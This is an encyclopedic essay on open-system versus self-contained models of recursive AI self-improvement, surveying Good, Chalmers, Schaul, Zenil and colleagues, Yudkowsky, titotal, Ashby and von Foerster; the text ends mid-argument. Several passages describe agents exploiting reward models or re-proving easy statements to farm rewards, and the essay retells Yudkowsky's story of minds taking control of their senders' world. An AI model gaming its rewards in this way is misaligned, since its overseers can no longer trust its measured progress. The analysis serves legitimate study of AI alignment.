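# Open-system and self-contained models of self-improving intelligence

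## What it means for a learning system to be open or self-contained

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. AI researchers disagree about what this process would need once it had started. In the self-contained model, a system could keep improving without new information from outside because its starting data, rules and computers are enough. In the open-system model, a system improves only while it keeps receiving information it did not produce, such as measurements, human work, experimental results or user reactions. In an intermediate view, machines take over much of research and speed it up but keep gathering data.

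### Good's machine

The classic statement of the idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, accelerating rise in machine capability driven by recursive self-improvement. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

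In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers frames the argument for an intelligence explosion in terms of generations of systems, each of which builds a more intelligent one. The generation time is how long a system takes to produce its better successor. This matters because a process that takes ten years per generation would be an explosion only in theory.

Stated that way, the argument includes no input from outside, but the rest of Good's paper describes many. His machine has an instructor, who teaches it much as one teaches a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. It needs good connections to its sense organs and its means of acting. Its designers find the right settings by speculation, theory and experiment. Good expected the machine to be easier to teach if it were something of a robot, because a robot's activity is concrete. He also answered a half-joking objection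 from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replied that the machine could instead improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment", which would also come from outside.

It is unclear how much these remarks settle, because most of them concern the first machine, and Good declined to guess on what principles later machines, designed by machines, would work. One can read him as holding that self-improvement needs teaching and experiment only to get started, or as never having considered whether it needs them afterward.

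Good (1962) had come closer to asking this a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined people building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it for a larger and more economical design. In an endnote he asked when a machine should reinforce itself, that is, treat its own performance as a success without a teacher. He offered one criterion, for a machine that sorts objects into classes. If the objects in each class also resemble one another in properties that the machine did not use for the sorting, it should reinforce the process that produced the classes. The judgment of success then depends on facts that the machine's own preferences did not determine, which is close to what later writers demand.

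An editor of the volume added an early version of the opposite worry, that human scientists might keep an advantage on some very hard problems, such as psychical research, because they pick up clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

### How a model learns

Today's systems learn mainly by two methods, and these draw on the outside in different ways.

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers give it a very large body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that really follows. They then adjust the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its behaviour, so as to give the real token a higher probability. As Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not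 Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, set it out, training lowers the quantity

L(θ) = −E [ Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁ ; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ for the token at position t, and E for the average over the training text. With base-2 logarithms, the loss at a position is 1 bit if the model gave the real token a probability of 1/2, and 4 bits if it gave it 1/16.

At this stage the model learns from text written mostly by people. Developers can also use synthetic data, which is generated by a model rather than recorded from people or the world. When models train on the output of earlier models, the later ones can lose accuracy or variety, which researchers call model collapse.

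Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. The learner, called an agent, takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and changes so that it does more of what led to reward. Because its actions affect what it encounters next, the agent produces part of its own training data.

A lot then depends on where the reward comes from. In one common arrangement, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and this "reward model" scores new answers in people's place. In another, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the model's final answer is right, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with several recent gains in coding and mathematics, but doubts that they carry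 over to the other abilities a system would need to improve itself.

A reward is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal, and the two can diverge when a system optimises the proxy. For example, if people tend to prefer long answers, a reward model that has learned this preference will give longer answers higher rewards. Writers on self-improvement therefore emphasise independent checks, which are tests of success that the learner's own judgements cannot change, such as the rules of a game, a proof checker, the execution of a program or a measurement. In a self-judging loop, by contrast, the system's own models both supply the training material and judge what is better.

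Many real checks fall somewhere between open and self-contained. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks formal tools such as proof checkers highest, followed by tests and program execution, then learned judges such as reward models, and lastly a model's confidence in itself.

Three more terms describe a learner's experience and what it gains from it. Coverage is the range of situations in that experience; a driving program trained only on dry roads has no coverage of snow. Sample efficiency is how much the system learns from a given amount of data. Transfer is the use of skills learned on one kind of task in another, as when practice with proofs helps with debugging code. The amount of outside input a system needs depends partly on how well it learns, because a system that learns more from each example and applies it to more tasks needs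 fewer examples.

### Schaul's closed system

Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind gives the most careful definition of the self-contained model in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He starts with a system that changes over time and has no inputs or outputs. The system contains an agent, which exchanges inputs and outputs only with the rest of the system. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, either by watching it or by copying it and testing the copy. If the measured performance keeps rising, Schaul calls the system and observer together an improvement process.

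The observer's score never reaches the agent, so the agent cannot learn from it. Instead, it has to learn from proxies that were inside the system from the start, such as a loss, a reward function, stored preference data or a critic (a component that grades outputs).

In Schaul's example, an agent reads and writes mathematical statements and proofs. The system also contains a proof verifier, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty store of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns a reward of +1 for each newly verified proof of a statement in the collection. The observer checks only whether the system has produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. The agent proves what it can, saves useful lemmas, uses them to prove more, and may eventually prove the hypothesis, all without outside input. Because the agent's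 reward differs from what the observer checks, the setup works only if pursuing the reward leads to a proof of the hypothesis. Schaul grants that mathematics is a favorable case, because the verifier removes most of the difficulty of getting good feedback.

Schaul calls such a process self-improvement when the agent's outputs influence its later learning, and *recursive* self-improvement when those outputs can also serve as its inputs, as they can in language. Good's argument also requires the agent to get better at improving itself. An agent could meet Schaul's definition by rereading its own proofs without making that kind of progress, so evidence of recursion in his sense is not yet evidence of an intelligence explosion.

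The definition excludes ongoing human judgement of answers and new observations of the world, both of which current AI development uses heavily. It allows human judgements collected before the system is closed. If developers train a reward model on a million human comparisons and then close the system, the comparisons count as starting data. Schaul attaches conditions to success, mainly on the quality of the feedback inside the system and the breadth of the agent's experience. He presents the closed case as the clearest one to think about but does not claim that it is practical. He expects that anyone who built a superhuman system would keep checking it and would probably intervene.

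Whether a system is closed also depends on where one draws its boundary. Suppose a developer reads the observer's score, dislikes it, rewrites the reward and starts a new run. The system was closed during each run, but the larger system that includes the developer was open throughout. A claim about what a system can do alone therefore depends on what one counts as the system, and Salvaggio has this sort of difficulty in mind when he asks what exactly the "self" in recursive self-improvement is.

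### Copying, checking and testing

Zenil and colleagues distinguish open from self-contained systems mainly by what determines whether a change is an improvement, and less by whether anything enters or leaves the system. They describe three loops that differ in how improvement is determined.

In a closed distributional loop, the current model generates examples and its successor learns to match them. A perfect successor would be identical to the current model, so the loop has no built-in tendency to produce better models.

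In an externally evaluated loop, the model may still generate almost everything, but a rule set, an environment, a verifier or a measurement determines which outputs are kept. For example, a program might propose faster versions of its own code and time them on a trusted benchmark, where the measured times do not depend on the program's confidence in its proposals.

A mechanism-seeking loop goes further. The system builds an explicit hypothesis about how something works (an equation, a causal model, a piece of code), derives consequences that it could not have recalled from its training data, and uses observation or formal proof to choose between rival hypotheses. Given an unfamiliar chemical reaction, it might write down a rate law, predict the yield at an untested temperature, and then run the reaction to check. The same neural network could be at the centre of all of these loops, which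 differ in how they treat its output.

This leads to the distinction their paper relies on most, between autonomy and isolation. A system is autonomous when it needs little human labour: it writes the code, allocates the computers and schedules its own searches. It is isolated when its training targets, evidence and evaluator all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. These are separate properties, though people often confuse them. An automated laboratory could run experiments for years with nobody in the building and still have its errors corrected every day by instrument readings. A project with a large staff could be isolated if the staff only passed a model's output back to it for grading. Zenil and colleagues add that even real data does not guarantee correction, since a large corpus corrects very little when it repeats what the model already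 represents.

### The case of Go

Self-play is training in which a system generates its own practice by playing against, or setting tasks for, copies of itself. A program that learns the board game Go this way starts with the rules and no skill, plays an enormous number of games against itself, and shifts towards the moves that win. It receives no human games or opinions after the start.

A Go program that learns through self-play is a closed system by Schaul's definition, and he treats self-play as a standard example of self-improvement. For Zenil and colleagues, it is not closed in the sense that matters, because the rules and the winning condition stay the same whatever the player comes to believe. Chen and colleagues call a loop closed when a system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review. A Go program training unattended would qualify, and so would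 the automated laboratory, which is open by the other two definitions.

These writers agree on the facts about Go, and all of them expect the program to improve, so self-play is a poor argument against either side. A defender of self-contained improvement who cites a Go program shows something that Zenil and colleagues already accept, because the closed loop they say does not improve by itself lacks what a Go program has.

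Zenil and colleagues stretch the word "outside" somewhat. The rules of Go are a few lines of code that have been in the same computer as the player from the beginning, so they are outside only the player's judgement. Schaul's usage is better for asking whether new information has to keep arriving, while Zenil and colleagues' is better for asking what could catch a mistake. It is clearest to use a separate term for each and call the Go program a self-contained system with an independent check.

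The main disagreement is about cases where nobody can write down the rules in advance. Chen and colleagues distinguish improvement against a fixed external evaluator from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes the criteria by which it counts as better. An intelligence explosion would have to be largely open-ended, since it would extend to every field and rebuild the methods of evaluation. Schaul thinks a closed system could in principle achieve this with enough separately scored tasks. Zenil and colleagues think that the more of its own evaluation a system produces, the harder it becomes to tell whether it is growing more competent or only agreeing with itself more.

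### What each position would cut off

The table classifies what may enter a loop. The self-contained column follows Schaul. The open column follows Zenil and colleagues, whose version of the open view does not require people to stay involved, though others who hold that view would insist on contact with other minds. The intermediate column describes automated research that keeps gathering data. "Deployment data" means records of how people use and react to a released system.

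| What may enter | Self-contained | Open | Intermediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting data | Keep, but add nothing later. A Go program can do without it. | Keep. Not enough alone, except where fixed rules do the checking. | Keep, and add to it. |
| Fixed rules (games, proof checkers) | Keep, installed before the start. | Keep. They count as outside correction. | Keep, above all for mathematics and code. |
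| Computing power | Keep. More of it raises the ceiling. | Keep. It cannot replace a check. | Keep. It may limit the pace. |
| Human judgement | Can be cut off after the start. | Can be cut off where another independent check does the job. | Can shrink as machines take over research. |
| Deployment data | Can be cut off. | Can be cut off if other evidence keeps arriving. | Keep. |
| Physical experiments | Can be cut off. | Keep for open-ended knowledge of the world; games and proofs can do without. | Keep, with machines designing and running them. |

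A system that needs no outside data can still depend entirely on outside supplies of computing power. This input is easy to overlook, and nobody proposes to cut it off. Schaul sets aside limits of scale because he considers them temporary if computing power and memory keep growing exponentially. That growth would itself come from outside, even though new chips carry no information about the world. *RSI Is the New AGI* collects reactions to Anthropic's account of self-improvement, including one from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who named "data and compute bottlenecks" as the obstacles.

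The systems in the open and intermediate columns are also more alike than the usual rhetoric suggests. Both keep taking new measurements, and both can run without people. They differ mostly in how fast they can improve. In an open system, even a much more capable researcher would still have to wait for new measurements at every turn of the loop, while in an intermediate one it could learn so much from each observation that the waiting would hardly slow it down.

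## The case for self-contained self-improvement

People who expect a machine to improve itself mostly from within start from the idea that designing a better mind is a thinking task, so a machine that thinks well enough would already have most of what the task requires. Such a machine is usually called a "seed AI", a term that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined in 1998. A seed AI would start out slightly better than people at solving problems in general. It would rewrite itself or design better AIs, the improved versions would do the same, and they would soon far surpass human intelligence.

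The ambition is much older than the term. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, traces it to the beginnings of computer science and analyses how the limits of computation restrict self-improving programs. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which answers an essay by the software engineer François Chollet, Yudkowsky says he would now ask more generally how a system's power grows as it gets more resources and more optimisation. Recursive self-improvement is only one part of that question. He notes that Go programs had just improved very fast without resembling a seed AI in any way.

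### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with separate premises, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong. As the philosopher Prinz (2013) summarises it, the first premise is that we will have artificial intelligence (AI) before long, because the brain is a machine and people will eventually emulate it. The second is that if there is AI, there will be AI+, which exceeds what ordinary human brains can do. Chalmers then repeats this step to argue that AI+ will lead to AI++, an intelligence far beyond the human level.

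The argument depends mostly on the step from AI to AI+. Chalmers supports this step by arguing that people will build AI by an *extendible* method, one that they can easily improve and that yields more intelligent systems when they do. He points out that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation seems to have the same problem, because perfecting an emulation only makes it more like the brain it copies. A very fast emulation would still be useful, but while emulation supports the premise that there will be AI, it gives little support to the premise that AI will lead to AI+.

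Training large neural networks looks more promising, since developers have kept getting more capable systems by scaling it up, but this has included training on more data. If the method is to train on everything people have written, people have to write more before it can be extended. The argument supports self-contained improvement only if the extendible parts are inside the system, such as its architecture or its way of learning, and the premises don't establish that.

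Repeating the step is also not automatic. The computer scientist J. S. Hall supposes that humans can, given long enough, build an artificial mind equal to their own. That mind could then build another at the same level, but it doesn't follow that either could improve itself without limit. There may be a threshold of ability above which a learner can keep improving forever, and human intelligence may fall just short of it. This is only a logical possibility, not evidence that such a threshold is likely, but a defender of seed AI still needs a reason to think the first machine will be above any such threshold.

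### Three conditions

Schaul states the argument most precisely. He claims that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if it gets good enough feedback, has broad enough experience, and has enough computing power and memory.

Good feedback has to be aligned with what the outside observer wants, and stay aligned as the agent changes. It also has to carry enough information to learn from, so it can't be very rare, very noisy or very late. This puts a heavy burden on whoever sets the system up, because reinforcement learning uses the reward to correct the agent's behaviour and has no way to correct the reward itself.

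Breadth of experience, or coverage, is a separate problem because the agent's own actions determine what it learns from. It may stop visiting situations that the observer cares about. It may also never try the right behaviour, and then a reward that ranks that behaviour first won't help.

Schaul bases the argument about computing power on past results. Fairly simple reinforcement learning methods, given enough experience and computation, have solved problems that people had thought out of reach, from backgammon and Go to olympiad mathematics.

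Schaul's example of a sealed system searching for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what the conditions require in practice. If the agent earned a reward only for proving the hypothesis itself, the feedback would be perfectly aligned but useless, because the agent would score zero on every attempt and have nothing to learn from. Schaul's reward therefore covers a collection of statements, some of them presumably easy, so that the agent can work up to harder ones. As the agent stores more lemmas, a statement that once needed a thousand-step proof may need only a twenty-step one, which the agent has a real chance of finding.

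The proof checker (Schaul suggests a program called Lean) prevents the agent from accepting a false theorem, but it does not ensure progress toward the right one. If the rules count a slightly different proof of the same statement as new, the agent can collect rewards indefinitely by re-proving easy statements. If the starting collection is mostly about finite groups, the agent may become very good at finite groups and never develop the tools that the Riemann hypothesis requires. A designer who noticed either problem after sealing the system could not fix it.

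Schaul's conditions are easier to accept as necessary than as sufficient. He derives their necessity, but his headline claim is that they are sufficient, and his evidence for that is mainly the record of reinforcement learning at scale, which comes largely from games and other tasks with clear scores. The claim also risks becoming true by definition. If "aligned" feedback means feedback that steers the agent correctly wherever it goes, and "broad enough" coverage means coverage of everything that matters, then it's hardly surprising that the agent succeeds. The remaining question is whether anyone could install such feedback and coverage in advance.

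Schaul says that nobody has an established recipe for this yet, and that none of the current methods of training language models would work. Predicting the next token ties the model to real text, but the target isn't close enough to what people want from the model, and it can't guide the model beyond that text. Human judgement is by definition aligned with what people want, but it comes from outside the sealed system. A reward model can operate inside the system, but the agent can learn to exploit it, and it becomes unreliable on material unlike its training data.

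### Language games

Schaul proposes using language games, a term he takes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them. In Schaul's version, a language game consists of rules, written as code, by which one or more agents exchange text, and a function that scores each player at the end. Debate, negotiation and role-play can all take this form. In a simple negotiation game, two copies of a model might have to divide a set of objects, each with its own private list of what the objects are worth, and each would score the total value of the objects it got. The exchange produces new text to learn from, and the score provides the feedback.

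Schaul proposes that the agent play thousands of narrow games, because it is quite feasible to write a reliable score for a narrow game but very hard to write one that captures everything an observer might want from an intelligent system. A "meta-critic" would decide which games are worth playing. Schaul argues that this job is easier than grading every answer, because the meta-critic can let the agent play a game for a while and drop it if the overall effect was bad.

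This makes the problem smaller, but part of it now falls to the meta-critic. The negotiation game can show who got the better deal, but not whether an agent that gets good deals has become any better at chemistry or at designing its successor. That depends on transfer, which the meta-critic has to judge without access to the observer's opinion. If its criterion for progress were slightly wrong, it would choose slightly wrong games, and the agent would become very good at them.

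The difficulty grows as the agent takes over more of the process. Since a game is code, a language model can write new ones, at first by varying old games and later by inventing its own. Schaul thinks processes that can keep generating games are a great place to start research. But he concedes that although the games have clear scores, there is no clear score for deciding how to improve by inventing and playing them. One candidate is to favour whatever the agent is currently learning fastest, but he calls it an open question whether that would keep the agent's practice broad and properly aimed.

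A further step is an agent that modifies its own workings, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by a seed AI. Schaul argues that such an agent has the highest potential, because any part of a system that cannot change limits what the system can become. Making that part changeable can raise the limit but never lower it, since the agent could always restore the old value. He adds that the learning process might interfere. This seems like a large exception, because an agent that has damaged its own judgement may no longer see any reason to restore the old value.

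Schaul thinks it may be far from simple to keep the system's text from drifting away from what the observer cares about, narrowing to a few themes, or collapsing altogether. More general judges, such as one AI grading another, can be exploited, especially once the material changes. He notes that Socrates was executed for corrupting the youth, so a process of endless questioning isn't guaranteed to remain acceptable to outside observers. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) raises a similar worry about current plans and argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

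Schaul illustrates his optimism by asking the reader to imagine Socrates and his circle talking undisturbed for thousands of years, with new members joining but nobody going out to look at the world. By now they could probably have worked out a great deal of mathematics and logic, and perhaps a better ethics than anyone has, but it is much harder to see how they could have found out that Jupiter has moons.

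### A message from the stars

The other main argument is that a system does need to observe the world, but a good enough reasoner would need to observe very little of it. Yudkowsky (2008) makes this argument through a story in *That Alien Message*.

In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, about one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. People record each change as a bit. The pattern approximately repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid of rows. The stars stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Researchers spend years studying the data. To avoid theories that fit only the data used to form them, they show the first 32 rows to students who have never seen the rest, and test the students' theories on the other 224. Two theories survive. The grid is a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space under one theory, and encodes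 a cellular automaton, a simple rule that generates each state of a pattern from the one before, under the other.

Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to show that it fits the first theory and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predict. The third grid forces a major revision of the physics people have inferred, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Eventually they work out the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' computer network and take control of matter in the senders' world. For the senders, whose time runs far more slowly, all this takes three days.

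Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his sensory data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of a falling apple. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

The mathematics behind this comes from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that would take infinite computing power to run. It considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis that takes *k* bits to write starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so each extra bit halves its weight. One bit of observation can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so roughly *k* bits of ideally informative evidence would be enough to make the true hypothesis the most probable. If, for illustration,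 the laws of physics took 10,000 bits to state, the message from the stars would contain over four hundred times as many.

This is a theoretical limit, and real evidence falls well short of it. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a redundant message contains no more information than its compressed version, and that a bit with no correlation to some quantity provides no information about it. Besides the laws of physics, a hypothesis that explains a video also has to describe a camera, a planet, an apple and how light from the apple becomes a row of numbers, which takes many more bits.

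The people in the story also start with mathematics and science that their civilisation built up over centuries of contact with its own world, which counts against reading the story as a case for isolation. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this point more generally. Its writer firmly believes that superintelligence is possible but rejects the idea that a mind could infer everything without knowing anything first, because new knowledge has to build on old, and a mind that knows little needs a lot of data to learn more.

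In Yudkowsky's story, years of study by the best minds on the planet did not settle whether the automaton theory was true, but 128 bits of new observation refuted it. The researchers are an open system that receives data extremely slowly, and the story illustrates how much they can do with each new batch.

### The falling apple

titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the webcam claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Yudkowsky's sentence can mean that the machine would think of the theory, or that the frames would give it good reason to believe the theory. titotal argues against the second reading, on the grounds that anyone can write down equations and that what matters is whether the machine could use what it had learned.

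titotal is generous about what a few frames can reveal. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the patterns near its centre shift more than those at its edges, some features vanish on one side and others appear on the opposite side. That is enough to guess that a solid object is moving in three dimensions. A third frame shows that motion can speed up. After that the returns fall quickly, because by the twentieth frame the machine knows how the apple accelerates, and the twenty-first tells it the same thing again.

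The frames don't show one mass attracting another. titotal calculates that the gravitational force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. titotal works out that the apples would move about the width of a hydrogen atom in ten seconds. This is roughly ten times too small because it leaves out dividing the force by the apple's mass, but a webcam couldn't detect the correct distance either. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a ball of about 160 kilograms and enclose it to keep out draughts.

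The simplest conclusion from the video is that apples do not attract each other. To explain their fall by the pull of another mass, the machine would have to suppose that this mass is off camera and some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on things, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship. Choosing general relativity over Newton's theory is harder still. Astronomers did it with measurements such as a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century.

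Then titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. The same pixels can come from a world in which the theory is false, so they can hardly establish it.

This seems to refute the stronger reading. It doesn't refute the weaker one, and one of titotal's own examples supports that reading. Einstein started towards general relativity from the idea that things fall inside an accelerating spaceship just as they do under gravity. A machine that knew enough geometry and saw that things of different mass fall at the same rate might well include general relativity in a long list of candidate theories. But it couldn't move the theory up the list, and a mind that wants to build something needs to know which theory is true.

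Yudkowsky's broader point, that a limit on what one can learn from data need not be close to what humans manage, also survives. But he hasn't claimed to have experimental support for it. In the LessWrong discussion *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, someone offered as evidence a program that had searched for conservation laws in physical data. One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky since he refers to what "I said a Bayesian superintelligence could do", dismissed it as "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo". He said its makers had told the program what kind of pattern to look for, and had picked the situation because it contained that pattern.

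titotal's conclusion is that an AI could get through the history of physics far faster than people did if it had the same information, but not without the experiments. This is a smaller concession to the open view than it first appears. People have already done those experiments, and the results are in the library.

### Getting more from the data that already exist

The current version of the argument holds that the data people have already collected contain far more than anyone has extracted from them. On this view, AI is limited by how it learns, and a machine could work out better learning algorithms for itself.

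A coin shows how two learners can get different amounts from the same data. Yudkowsky's reply for MIRI uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts with no opinion about how often a coin comes up heads. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next flip a probability of heads of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 1/2 before any flips and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If sixteen flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the rule gives 1/2 again, because there are eight of each. A person looking at the same flips sees the pattern and predicts the next one with near certainty. The person has no extra data but can represent a kind of pattern that the rule cannot. Yudkowsky ranks learners roughly, with Laplace's rule near the bottom, humans well above it and Solomonoff induction at the top, and he sees no reason why progress should stop at the human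 level. But if the coin is fair, no learner does better than 1/2 in the long run.

*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to language models. It cites AlphaGo, which learned from human games and beat the best humans, and AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and became stronger still. It concludes that the real limits are things like architecture and the amount of computation. It also argues that predicting what people write requires understanding the world they write about. Its example is Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. Johannes Kepler later worked out from these records that the planets move in ellipses, which Brahe had never realised. A model that had to predict the next entry in Brahe's tables would have a reason to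 discover the same thing.

Kepler's discovery of elliptical orbits in Brahe's tables supports the argument but also shows its limits. Brahe's positions were accurate to about one arcminute, a sixtieth of a degree. That was enough to determine the ellipses, but the drift in Mercury's orbit that supports general relativity is less than one arcminute per century, so even a much more capable astronomer could not have found it in the tables. Whether existing data suffice therefore depends on what one wants to know, and the claim that they do is most plausible in fields where people have measured a lot but understood little.

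The claim need not cover every field at once, though. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts that AI will become superhuman at AI research inside a data centre and invent a learning algorithm there that needs no more examples than a person does. Learning algorithms can generalise better than the networks they train. The same algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a network that has mastered chess is poor at Go. An algorithm that AI discovered by practising on virtual tasks would therefore probably work on real ones too. Humans learn to talk from far less language than a model reads, which shows that learning from so few examples is possible.

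It is hard to judge from past progress how much better algorithms can get on a fixed stock of data. Software improvements have made AI training much more efficient, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain may have come from better data rather than better ways of learning. If so, some of the apparent progress in learning more from the same data came from people supplying different data, and that part might not continue in a sealed system.

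### Needing some experience and needing a lot

Chollet had accused believers in an intelligence explosion of imagining a brain in a jar that could become arbitrarily intelligent regardless of its surroundings. In the same 2017 reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says he is not aware that he, the philosopher Nick Bostrom or any other major technical voice in the field has ever claimed that problem-solving can happen independently of its environment. He accepts as a mathematical truth that a general learner needs some experience before it can handle a specific problem.

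He denies that much follows from this. A proof that a learner needs some experience does not show that it needs a lot, or that getting it will take thirty years rather than three days. For example, if a coin comes up heads 73 per cent of the time, Laplace's rule will be roughly right after a dozen flips and quite close after a couple of hundred, so a learner that knew the figure from the start would have only a brief advantage.

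This complaint about a common mistake is fair, but it doesn't show that the amount is small either. In the coin's case, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of flips, so a tenfold gain in precision takes a hundred times as many. A learner that has to tell 73.00 per cent from 73.01 therefore needs far more flips than one that only has to predict the next flip. Yudkowsky's argument leaves open whether "some" is a little or a lot, which depends on the problem.

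His most persuasive case is AI research itself. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster in a virtual world, with computers but no way to perform new experiments in physics or biology. Progress would not be a thousand times faster, because they would have to wait for their programs to run. He suggests it might be fifty times faster, whereas giving today's researchers computers that are a thousand times faster would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. These figures are guesses, but the thought experiment illustrates what is special about AI research, which is that its experiments happen inside computers. Researchers can test a new training method by running it and measuring the result, without a physical experiment.

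He then asks why, if AlphaGo Zero could surpass human knowledge of Go by practising alone, an "AGI Zero" couldn't surpass human knowledge of how to reason, investigate and learn from published papers. He adds that human civilisation also taught itself, with no aliens to learn from. That is true, but civilisation could learn from the world, including from failed harvests and collapsed bridges. Even the imagined AGI Zero is learning how to investigate, a skill that would be of little use to a system that never observed anything.

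It is hard to find anyone who defends the pure model as a forecast. Yudkowsky disowns it. In Forethought's account, the AI first checks itself against some real tasks, then gathers real-world data for a few months once it has its better algorithm. According to VentureBeat's *Thinking Machines challenges OpenAI's AI scaling strategy*, Rafael Rafailov of Thinking Machines Lab expects the first superintelligence to be "a superhuman learner". This sounds like the sample efficiency argument, but his learner proposes experiments and uses its environment to verify them. Schaul defends the closed system, but only in principle. He ends his paper by noting the irony of submitting it to other academics for scrutiny when he could have stayed in a closed system and talked to himself.

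## The case that intelligence depends on continuing outside input

In the 1950s, cyberneticians, who studied control and feedback in animals and machines, were already asking where the order in a self-improving system comes from. Two of their answers are directly relevant to whether such a system needs its surroundings.

### Ashby's chess player

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who built machines that adapt. His *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?* (1952) concludes, contrary to an old argument, that a machine can show more design than its maker put into it, as long as the maker builds it to use information from its own experience. The editor of a later collection, which also contains Ashby's *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), infers that the true designer of such a machine is its builder together with the environment that sends it information.

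In his 1956 paper, Ashby treats intelligence as selection, because producing candidate answers is easy. His example is the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1, which has 13 symbols. If each could be any of 50 letters and signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, possible strings, so 73 binary digits are enough to encode the equation. Ashby calculates that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, turning left or right as they collide, spell out that code more than a hundred thousand times a second. Unlike the air, a mathematician rejects false equations such as cos²x + sin²x = 2.

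A designer with limited powers of selection can still build something that selects far better. Suppose a man who needs a plumber knows only two, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, a choice of one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a choice of 15.6 bits. In the same way, a designer can specify what counts as success and leave the machine to find what achieves it. Ashby had built a small example, the homeostat, from four connected boxes of components, each with a needle. Whenever the needles left their central positions, the machine tried new settings from a table of random numbers until they came back. It chose from about 300,000 combinations, and Ashby had not worked out beforehand which would succeed.

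*Principles of the self-organizing system* (Complexity Digest, 2022), a notice about a later paper by Ashby, stresses that he attributed the homeostat's new behaviour entirely to this randomisation, not to any innate tendency in the machine to change itself.

This argument shows that a machine can surpass its designer, but that it needs a source of variation and a test that rejects most of what the source produces. Neither has to supply information about the outside world. Ashby suggests a noisy vacuum tube as the source, and its noise contains no information about chess. The test can be the rules of chess, which fit inside the machine. A program that varied its play at random and kept whatever beat its earlier versions could outplay its designer without receiving any new information, so the "environment" in Ashby's answer can be a chessboard simulated in the same computer.

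His other example is harder to make self-contained. He imagines a machine that looks for a way to organise society so that there are fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family. He connects this machine to the real economy, which rules out proposals until one works. Nobody has a set of rules for the economy that could be used to test the proposals instead.

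### Von Foerster's magnetic cubes

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian American physicist who founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, made a stronger claim at a 1959 conference on self-organising systems, where he told his hosts, "There are no such things as self-organizing systems!" His address appeared in print in 1960 and is the first chapter of the collection *Understanding Understanding* (von Foerster, 2003).

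His proof uses the second law of thermodynamics, which says that the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of an isolated system doesn't fall. Suppose a shell that lets nothing through encloses a self-organising system and its environment. If the system becomes more orderly, its entropy falls, and the entropy of the environment has to rise by at least as much:

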